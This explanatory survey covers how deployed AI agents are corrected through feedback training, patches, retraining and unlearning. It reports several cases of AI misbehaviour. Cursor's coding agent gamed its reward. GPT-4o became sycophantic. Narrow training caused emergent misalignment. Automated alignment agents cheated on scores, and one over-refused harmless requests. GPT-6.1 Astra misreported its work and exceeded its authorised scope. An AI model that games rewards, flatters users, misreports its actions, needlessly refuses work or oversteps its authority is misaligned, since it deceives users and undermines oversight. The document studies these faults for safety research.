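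Ordinary training on the same data was unreliable. On tasks with long inputs and short outputs, phi-4 scored 46.5 before training, 39.0 after supervised fine-tuning and 32.6 after DPO, but 52.6 with UNO. Supervised fine-tuning did help Qwen on short tasks. When Wang and colleagues removed the grouping from UNO, it scored below the untrained model on one of two sets of tasks. Kansal and colleagues similarly lost the benefit of their adapters when they pooled all the lessons in a single adapter.

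The shop's 500-dollar limit is arbitrary, so a model can't predict it, and UNO would treat the most useful correction in the log as suspect. UNO would probably use that correction only to criticise drafts, which could still work but takes extra computation on every such request.

SLIFT and UNO also improved in a second round, which used new feedback on the updated model's responses. This is encouraging, but two rounds are too few to rule out the kind of decay that Kongsilp saw, since his self-judging agents also did well at first.

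Purchases are a more reliable signal than what customers write. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from a shopping agent on JD.com, a large Chinese retailer. Its method, LOFA, first uses reinforcement learning to train the agent to rank the product the customer bought as high as possible. It then trains the agent on follow-up messages, where the teacher is a copy of the model that can see the customer's next message.

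| What the agent learned from | Ranked the purchased product first | Resolved the customer's complaint, according to a judge model |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 26.8% | about 55% |
| Purchases | 41.1% | 57% |
| Follow-up messages | 27.8% | 60% |
| Purchases, then follow-up messages | 42.1% | 60% |

Each signal mainly improved what it measured. The data came from real customers, but the test was offline and no customer talked to the new agent, so we don't know whether it would have sold more or caused fewer returns.

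One example shows why the judge's approval isn't enough. A customer wanted an outfit delivered the same day, but the original agent offered sets that would arrive the next day. The trained agent recommended sets from two of the same brands and told the customer that they qualified for 30-minute delivery. The judge marked the problem as solved, but nothing in the example confirms the delivery claim.

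### Does it work with live users?

The best results from live use come from code completion, where the user's next keystrokes show what the agent should have written. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a completion model for Tencent's coding assistant on such corrections. The software records the code before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer has finished editing between those two sections, and treats the resulting code there as the correct completion. Another model trims this code to a sensible length, and a checker removes bad examples. The team then trains the completion model on the remaining examples with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

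Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's own programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Outside users accepted 37.55% of the trained model's suggestions, compared with 25.01% of the earlier version's. Inside the company, the share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, which suggests that the acceptance rate didn't rise just because the model made fewer low-confidence suggestions.

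The five-month rise is weaker evidence for a self-improving loop than it looks. Dong and colleagues used a fixed set of 50,000 examples for their main training and spent the period improving how they extracted, filtered and mixed the data. They don't describe a randomised comparison behind the headline figures, so changes in the users or their projects may have contributed to the rise. The code a programmer leaves behind may also be a quick hack, which the model would then learn to suggest.

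Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its models from live use much more often. In *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025), the company illustrates its approach with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should speak up only when $p$ is above 25%. Cursor needed about two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both changes are relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly moved ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and the benefit was fewer interruptions.

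Cursor later did the same with Composer, its coding agent, and released new versions as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through Real-Time RL* (2026) describes two ways the agent exploited the reward. The training program had been discarding runs with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making an invalid call on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the reward in both cases. A refund agent that loses points only for unapproved payments could similarly learn to avoid the penalty by asking customers for more and more photos.

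With robots, a person can step in before a mistake is complete. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used this in 2025 to train a model called $\pi^*_{0.6}$. The robot practises a task, and an operator takes over when something goes wrong, showing it how to recover from its own mistakes. DAgger uses the same kind of data. A second model learns from the outcomes to predict how close the robot is to finishing, and the robot's policy then learns which actions made more progress than expected.

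According to the company, this more than doubled the rate of successful work on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved failures. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. In each round, the researchers trained again from the pretrained model instead of continuing from the latest version, to stop small errors from building up. Kongsilp's agents had no such restart. Training this way is much closer to repeating a training stage than to applying a nightly patch.

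### How did user ratings help to make GPT-4o a flatterer?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. A thumbs-down often shows that something went wrong, but users can also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update as a whole weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably made the shift toward flattery worse. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolates the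 effect of the ratings, so we don't know how much of the problem they caused.

Before the release, the automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in a live comparison seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the model because the other results were good, a decision it later called wrong. The live comparison was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied on users' approval, which had contributed to the fault.

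The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The company has since said it will treat such problems as a reason to stop a release, even when the measured results are good.

OpenAI could return to the old model because it still had a copy and knew which update had caused the problem. A shop whose agent changes every night would also need to keep earlier versions, and might have to test dozens of them to find the last one that still asked the manager.

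## What else changes when one behaviour is corrected?

Training an agent on one correction can change how it behaves in cases the developer never considered. The refund agent might start sending every refund to a manager (overgeneralisation), get worse at an unrelated job such as translating complaints (forgetting), or become generally less honest with customers (a shift in conduct). Overgeneralisation is the easiest to reduce, because the developer can add training examples in which the agent's behaviour should stay the same. All three are hard to rule out, since it takes thousands of test cases to detect a rise in errors from 2% to 3%.

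### Why does an agent apply a correction too widely?

Suppose every training example shows the agent asking the manager about a refund above 500 dollars. An agent that asks about all refunds fits these examples as well as one that checks the amount, so nothing in the training favours the narrower rule. A written rule can also be too broad, but a person can read it and add the missing 500-dollar threshold.

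In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied this using 100 pieces of feedback that each apply only in some situations. One was to answer specific Python questions with code and no explanation. Their method, C3PO, turns each piece of feedback into three sets of prompts.

| Prompts | Python example | Refund example | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | Write a queue class in Python | A 900-dollar refund without approval | The model's answer after it revises it to follow the feedback |
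| Near scope | Is Python or Julia more popular for language processing? | A 450-dollar refund, or a 900-dollar one that a manager has approved | The model's original answer |
| Out of scope | When did the Haitian revolution begin? | A change of address | The model's original answer |

GPT-4 writes the first two sets, and the third comes from an existing collection. C3PO applies DPO to the in-scope answers, with the revised answer as the chosen one and the original as the rejected one, and adds ordinary imitation of the original answers elsewhere:

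$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(D_{\text{in}}) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{out}}) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{near}})$$

The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how strongly training protects the old behaviour. The table shows results for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights. GPT-4 or a simple program scored each answer from −1 to 1 on how much better it followed the feedback than the original answer did.

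| Method | Improvement where the feedback applies | Change where it doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Imitation of the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The last column averages absolute changes, so it includes chance differences between two answers and isn't directly comparable with the column before it. In the last two rows, though, adding examples of what to leave alone cut the unwanted change by more than two thirds and also made the model follow the feedback better where it applied. Critical Step Optimization trains only on corrected pairs, so it could also cause unwanted changes. This result may not carry over, however, because most of the feedback concerned the style of an answer and none of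 it involved a task with several tool calls.

A developer can also protect the old behaviour too strictly. When Stephan and colleagues made the model match its full original probabilities where the feedback didn't apply, instead of imitating its original answers, the model followed the feedback much less well in the cases the feedback was meant for.

More recent work uses the same idea. Tang and colleagues' 2026 test for stored rules has three similar groups of cases. SLIFT's second adapter did badly without examples of responses to leave unchanged. The near-scope cases are the easiest to neglect. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) warns that mixing general examples into training may protect reasoning on general prompts but leave it damaged on prompts close to the corrected behaviour, though its experiments didn't test this.

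### What predicts forgetting?

Because tasks share weights, fine-tuning a model for one task can make it much worse at others. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on general abilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points. On problems that combined mathematics with an instruction such as using only lowercase letters, the share of correct solutions rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following the instruction. A refund agent could likewise learn to ask the manager but forget how to fill in the request.

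Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that they could predict forgetting without testing any old task. Their measure is the KL divergence between the old policy $\pi_0$ and the new policy $\pi$, averaged over situations $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_0(a \mid x)}{\pi(a \mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose the shop penalises only unapproved payments. Three new policies that each pay immediately in 1% of cases would then do equally well, but they are at different distances from the old policy.

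| Policy | Pay at once | Ask the manager | Question the customer | KL from the old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0 |
| New, with the old balance between the alternatives | 1% | 66% | 33% | 2.6 |
| New, nearly always asks the manager | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.9 |
| New, nearly always questions the customer | 1% | 1% | 98% | 3.3 |

Reinforcement learning trains on the agent's own actions, so it tends towards whichever of these policies is closest to the agent's current one. Supervised fine-tuning moves the agent to whatever policy the examples show, however different it is. The closest policy isn't always best for the shop, which may not want the agent to question a third of these customers.

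The experiments used either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning to train a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool calls. They covered dozens of settings for each method and then tested the model on six unrelated benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left its scores on those benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially. A simulated robot showed the same pattern.

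Shenfeld and colleagues measured the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting more precisely in a small image network that learned to tell odd digits from even ones. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in that network and 71% in the language models. The size of the weight change explained only 34% to 58% in the image network, depending on how they measured it. These results count against limiting how far the weights move, which Zhu and colleagues did when they changed stored facts.

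The choice of training examples mattered more than the algorithm. A network given supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to its existing behaviour forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. In a separate test on chemistry questions, training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. Training on pairs of right and wrong answers from outside the model caused as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning, so corrections written by a stronger model could also cause forgetting.

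Other results complicate this account:

- Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's earlier abilities even though it moved the model further in KL. But they measured KL on the old tasks, not the new one, and their reinforcement learning started from the model they had already fine-tuned.
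- *Retaining by Doing* (2025) shows in a simplified mathematical setting that supervised fine-tuning can forget less if the starting policy has a single peak. A refund agent that pays at once 98% of the time may be closer to that case.
- In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), examples from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. The fine-tuned Qwen model even beat the reinforcement-learning models on one test outside its training area. A developer who needs outside corrections may therefore do better to take them from a closely related model.

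### Can a model learn from examples without forgetting?

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but a developer may have nothing except corrected examples. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this case, called SDFT. Like Alakuijala and colleagues' training on hints, SDFT uses the same model as teacher and student. However, the teacher is given an expert's answer instead of a hint, and it assesses the student's own response token by token.

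On a test of tool calls, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights got 42% right by itself and, unsurprisingly, 100% right when it could see the expert's answer. The teacher, which is the model with the answer in view, stayed fairly close to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the same examples. When the researchers taught one model chemistry, tool use and medical questions in sequence, it kept each skill with SDFT, but with supervised fine-tuning it lost earlier skills as it learned the next.

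SDFT depends on how well the model learns from an example in its context. In chemistry, it beat supervised fine-tuning by seven points on a model with 14 billion parameters and by four points on one with 7 billion, but did worse on one with 3 billion. It also took about four times as long to train and did not fully prevent forgetting.

A closely related method, SDPO, whose teacher sees feedback or a correct solution, did much worse over a longer sequence of tasks. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared SDPO with reinforcement learning by GRPO, training on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn.

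| | Before training | SDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, after the mathematics stage | 32.7% | 56.4% | 44.7% |
| Competition mathematics, after all four stages | 32.7% | 34.4% | Above the starting score |
| Tool use, after all four stages | 48.9% | 9.9% | Above the starting score |

These SDPO results are for a fixed teacher. A version whose teacher gradually followed the student collapsed completely after the third stage. SDFT's teacher also follows the student by default, so a moving teacher alone can't explain the collapse. The tasks and the information the teacher saw also differed between the two methods.

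Wang and colleagues argue that using the student's own responses determines where it gets corrected, but the teacher determines what it learns there. A teacher that has been shown one solution may favour its wording or format even when other answers are equally good. Training then changes the student more than the task requires. SDFT had a mild form of this problem, in which students sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when they had no text. A refund agent might similarly become curt with customers if its teacher is given a curt note from a manager.

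*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) presents a theorem that self-distillation preserves what the model has already learned, but the SDPO results show that not every version does so in practice.

### Does a small adapter prevent side effects?

A small adapter reduces forgetting, partly because it learns less. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared adapters of different ranks with full fine-tuning on a Llama model with 7 billion weights. After training on programming instructions, the average score on three tests of common sense and science was 0.509 with a rank-64 adapter and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. But the adapter scored only 0.417 on a programming test after four passes through the data, while the best score with full fine-tuning was 0.497.

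A model trained with a rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on programming and forgot less. In mathematics, the adapter barely reduced forgetting, and the two methods scored 0.567 and 0.559 on the old abilities after the longest training. Developers can therefore adjust the rank to balance learning against forgetting, but the tradeoff depends on the task.

The size of the adapter's weights matters as well as its rank. Using a simplified model of attention, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) found signs that forgetting sets in once the change exceeds a certain size (*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*). Network depth had a similar effect. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) recovered roughly four points of lost ability by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, though the model learned somewhat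 less well.

Using a low-rank adapter does not protect the near-scope cases. C3PO and plain DPO both trained rank-64 adapters, and although C3PO did better, plain DPO still overgeneralised badly. A low rank does not prevent a shift in conduct either, since researchers have produced one with adapters of rank 1, the lowest possible.

### Can narrow training change an agent's general conduct?

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), their training set had 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. After training on it, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a broad range of other questions. The same paper reports the effect after training on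 incorrect advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and it is harder to spot when filtering training data by eye.

The share of misaligned answers after training on risky or bad advice varies widely. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised the share from 0% to 40.7%. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six smaller models on three kinds of such advice, and only one showed a significant effect, at 18% ± 8. The researchers attribute this result to the ordinary chat data they mixed into the training.

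The leading explanation is that the model learned to represent personas, or kinds of character, during pretraining. If thousands of examples all contain harmful advice, strengthening one harmful persona helps the model fit them all at once, and that persona then affects its other answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found internal features that represent personas in four open models. Misaligned training strengthened features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those linked to safety and to being an assistant. Artificially strengthening single features in a normal model made up to 62% of its answers misaligned, and adjusting them in a misaligned model brought its rate of misaligned answers nearly back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated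 these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

This is good evidence that the features can control the behaviour, but it doesn't show which narrow training sets will trigger them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effect varies considerably between questions, so a short conduct test could easily miss it.

Teaching the refund agent to ask a manager is very different from training a model on harmful advice, and these experiments give little reason to expect that such teaching would make the agent malicious. The greater risk comes from bad examples in the log, such as unapproved payments that pleased customers. None of these experiments tested whether a few such examples among many good ones would change an agent's general behaviour.

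### Does a little good data undo the damage?

Early results suggested that correcting one behaviour can also reduce broader misalignment. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) reports that 35 training steps on secure code realigned a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code. Correct health advice also worked, although the experimenters suspected that it mainly suppressed the misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports tests of 12 kinds of aligned data on models misaligned in 12 ways. Most combinations left little misalignment in all three open models, whether or not the aligned data was related to the original fault.

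More recent work suggests that the repair may be incomplete. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) trained models on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. Much of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers matched the length of the responses, and the models could become misaligned again. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on one narrow skill reduced misalignment only in models where the harmful training had damaged that skill. It did not help a model trained on bad medical advice, which had become better at the skill.

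If bad examples have entered the refund agent's training, going back to an earlier checkpoint is therefore safer than adding good examples on top. A developer who can't go back should test the repaired agent on questions unlike those in the good data, and with answers of similar length.

### How much testing does a claim of no side effects need?

If the corrected agent handles 300 address changes without a mistake, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. The same calculation gave a limit of 5% for 59 clean cases. At a million conversations a year, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 failures.

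A clean run is also an unrealistic standard for tasks the agent sometimes got wrong before. An agent with a steady failure rate of 2% has only about a 0.2% chance of passing 300 cases in a row. The developer needs to know whether the rate has risen, which takes far more cases. For a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the usual approximation for the number of cases per version is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

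Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 2% to 3%, $n$ is about 3,800 cases per version. With 300 cases per version, the developer would expect six failures before the correction and nine after it, and would detect the rise only about 12% of the time.

Running both versions on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed to detect new failures. If the correction breaks 1% of cases, fixes none, and leaves every other result unchanged, about 790 cases are enough. But if each failure is largely due to chance, using the same cases gives almost no reduction.

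Testing many kinds of task also makes a false alarm more likely. If tests on 20 kinds of task are independent and each has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. A stricter threshold for each kind of task reduces that chance but requires even more cases.

All these numbers hold only if the cases are independent. If the 300 tests are ten rewordings each of 30 situations, and results within a situation have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 tests give only about as much information as 55 independent ones. Finding no failures then puts an upper bound of roughly 5% on the failure rate.

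In the SDPO experiments, performance fell most on tasks partly related to the training, and mostly improved on very similar and very distant tasks. If the budget for testing the refund agent is limited, it may therefore be better to run more tests on exchanges, store credit and cancelled orders than on password resets.

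## When is retraining the better remedy?

Retraining is the better remedy when many faults have one cause that the developer can find and remove. If the cause stays in the data or the reward, the retrained model will probably learn the same faults. Targeted corrections are almost always cheaper for a handful of separate faults. The experiments that come closest to comparing the two methods directly concern outdated knowledge and general conduct, not an agent's decisions in a task.

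### What can retraining fix that patches can't?

Suppose the shop trained its refund agent with a reward for closing cases quickly. The agent now pays large refunds without approval, skips identity checks, marks complaints as solved too early, and tells customers that their parcels are on the way without checking. A developer could write a patch for each of these four faults from the log, but the agent has learned to hurry, so it will probably also cut corners in situations that aren't in the log yet. Removing the reward for speed and repeating the reinforcement learning could fix both the logged faults and the ones nobody has noticed.

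Emergent misalignment shows that one narrow cause can affect behaviour in many unrelated situations. Cursor changed the reward when its coding agent learned to dodge penalties.

Patches can also interact. One patch might require the agent to ask a manager about refunds above 500 dollars, and a later one might forbid it from keeping a regular customer waiting. Each works when tested alone, but they conflict when a regular customer wants a refund of more than 500 dollars for a broken laptop. With 37 patches, there are 666 pairs that could conflict.

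A later model may not need the patches. For example, a reminder to quote the refund rule before summarising it is useful for a model that misreads rules, but wastes prompt space for one that doesn't. Some patches, such as the adapters in Self-Direction, can't be moved to the new model.

Anthropic has some evidence that better training reduces a whole class of faults. In an assessment of security incidents involving its models, it found that biased reasoning had decreased over successive production models, and it suspects that updated training environments caused the decrease. But Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause of the incidents, so this evidence only weakly supports the idea that one repair would have prevented them.

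Retraining is slow, however. Post-training alone took about nine days for Olmo 3. The refund agent would keep paying refunds in the meantime, so the shop would need an approval check in the refund tool even if it chose to retrain.

Retraining also requires more testing. After a patch to the refund rule, the developer can concentrate on refunds and similar cases, but any behaviour may have changed after retraining. Detecting a rise in errors from 2% to 3% takes 3,800 cases for each kind of task, so checking 20 kinds would take 76,000. The new model can have faults that the old one lacked, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery.

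### Is it cheaper to update a model than to train it again?

Retraining can be the better remedy when a model's knowledge needs updating. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) compared updating with retraining, using 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. To test updating, the researchers trained a model with 3 billion weights on the first month and then gave it a small update for each later month. To test retraining, they trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs roughly two years apart, each on all the data available up to its cutoff.

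The best updates used replay, which mixes old data into each round of training. Half of each month's tokens came from the new pages, and the other half came equally from all the earlier months. The peak learning rate also fell from month to month.

The table shows each method's loss minus the loss of a model trained from scratch on all the data up to July 2024, so lower is better. A difference of 0.082 means the model gave the correct next token about 8% less probability on average.

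| Method | Tokens used | Older pages | Current pages | Future pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates without replay | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Updates with replay and a falling learning rate | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| The same with half the tokens | 220 billion | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.171 |
| Seven models trained from scratch | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

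With 440 billion tokens, the updated model practically matched the retrained models on older pages and beat them on current and future pages, while using 62% less computing. The retrained models were at a disadvantage on current pages because each had to stay in use for about two years.

The saving also depends on counting all seven retrainings. The last one used only 220 billion tokens, half as many as the updated model, and averaged 50.6 on 22 standard tests, compared with 49.3 for the updated model. Updating therefore suits a developer who always needs a current model, but one who needed only the final model could have trained it from scratch on fewer tokens.

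Replay was essential for remembering the older pages. Penalising changes to important weights reduced the loss on those pages only from 0.082 to 0.055, and penalising changes in the model's outputs didn't help. But replay can also make a model worse on newer material. On documentation for PyTorch, a fast-changing programming library, the loss for current versions was 0.070 with replay and −0.002 without it. On NumPy, an older library, retraining from scratch worked better than every kind of update.

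Earlier studies by Gupta and colleagues (2023) and Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) covered at most seven updates and suggested raising the learning rate back to about its original peak for each one. Li and colleagues got the best results for current pages with a peak one-thirtieth of that used in the first training, probably because their updates were smaller and more frequent.

These results don't show how to correct an agent's decisions. The models only predicted text and had no instruction training, and a model that predicts this year's web pages well can still pay 900 dollars without asking for approval. Replay could even do harm here. Most old web pages are still worth remembering, but the refund agent's old logs contain the habit the developer wants to remove, so the developer would have to take out the unapproved payments before replaying the logs.

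### What if the developer can't find all the bad data?

Machine unlearning is the study of how to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples. Researchers usually measure success against a model retrained from scratch without those examples.

Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the part to forget, and $A$ the training procedure. Training is random, so retraining without $F$ gives a probability distribution over models, written $A(D \setminus F)$. Exact unlearning produces models with this same distribution. Approximate unlearning only has to come close to it. In one common definition, the probability of any set of outcomes may differ from its probability under retraining by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that factor is about 1.11.

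The best-known exact method is SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021. It splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. To remove an example's influence, the developer retrains only the model trained on its shard. With 20 equal shards, removing one conversation takes about a twentieth of the computing needed for full retraining. But the conversations behind an agent's bad habit are likely to be spread across many shards. If 60 of them are spread at random, they will fall in about 19 of the 20 shards on average, and the method will save almost no computing.

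Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead, for example by training it to give the unwanted answers less probability. TOFU, a 2024 benchmark by Maini and colleagues, tests these methods on models trained on facts about 200 invented authors. It compares each model after unlearning with one trained without the data on the authors to be forgotten. None of the methods originally tested matched that model convincingly, but they were simple, and later ones may do better.

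Both kinds of unlearning normally require a full list of the bad data. In 2024, Goel and colleagues studied corrective unlearning, where the developer knows only some of the corrupted examples. In their tests on image classifiers, most unlearning methods needed most of the bad data to be identified, and so did retraining from scratch. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights that matter most for the known bad examples, had limited success when only a small part of the bad data was identified.

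Suppose 1,000 conversations taught the shop's agent to pay without approval, and the developer finds 300 of them. If the developer retrains without those 300, the other 700 are still in the training data. A patch that uses the 300 to teach the general rule could work better, because the rule also covers the 700 that the developer missed. Retraining is the right standard only when the developer can remove the cause, or can add enough correct examples to outweigh what remains.

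### Can a small fix do the work of a whole training stage?

The closest comparison for behaviour comes from researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude models design small rounds of safety training. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier agent that reduced faults such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help.

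The main experiments dealt with ten faults, one at a time, in small open models:

| Fault | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request hidden in a trick prompt |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool result |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage |
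| Deception | Says under pressure what it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user really wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

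Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, read the scores and tried again. The agents were not allowed to use test data or copy answers from a stronger model. Each benchmark was scored by how much of the gap to a perfect result the training closed, so a rise from 60% to 80% counted as 50%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks, and that mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

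The researchers rejected any model that had become measurably worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Many of these methods protected old behaviour much as C3PO did. About 63% included a way to keep the model close to its original version, such as replaying ordinary instructions, and 55% used pairs of nearly identical examples, such as the same question with and without user pressure. The training objective also mattered. For sycophancy, plain supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6.0% of the gap. Adding a term that trained the model towards the probabilities of a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%, and removing all restrictions on the method raised it to 26.4%. Each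 figure comes from a single series of attempts.

Optimising for a single benchmark produced a fix for prompt injection that largely failed on other benchmarks, which is what supporters of retraining worry about. The fix closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark the agents could see, but only 2.0% on a second. On a third the figure was −11.9%, meaning the model got worse.

In a longer experiment, agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion weights. The easiest way to make the model look safer was to have it refuse more requests, and 69 of the 73 versions that failed the side-effect checks refused too many harmless ones. The highest-scoring version, at 48.0, was one of these. The best version that passed the checks scored 21.6.

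The comparison with a full training stage used an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, while the full alignment training used for the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

This is an impressive result for so little data, but it makes the small fix look better than it is. Sonnet 5 chose its best attempt using the same simulated conversations that produced the final score. The released model's training had to cover far more than ten faults, and the early checkpoint had already had some alignment training. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Since the fix was made to an unfinished model, the experiment can't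 show whether ten separate patches to a finished model would work together.

Developers may also trust such fixes too readily. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often an agent resubmitting an unchanged method to get a lucky score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even honest automated research can contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Anthropic's summary says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but the paper says only that they largely preserved capabilities and may have harmed some that nobody measured.

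### Why did OpenAI hold back GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back.

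An improvement in the model may also explain some of this. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less likely to ease off when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. If the same training produced both the persistence and the overstepping, patching each kind of overstepping separately would leave the cause in place. A refund agent trained never to give up might similarly look for a way around a missing approval. This is only a plausible reading, because the reports describe no experiment that traces the two changes to one cause.

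The case also suggests that a new version can easily lose ground. For the previous model, OpenAI had built a test of whether an agent with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so at a rate of 48%, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Within a month, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1, partly because of concerns about whether it stayed within scope. The two findings come from different tests, so they don't prove that further training undid the improvement. OpenAI pointed out in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a score of 0% doesn't prove a model is reliable.

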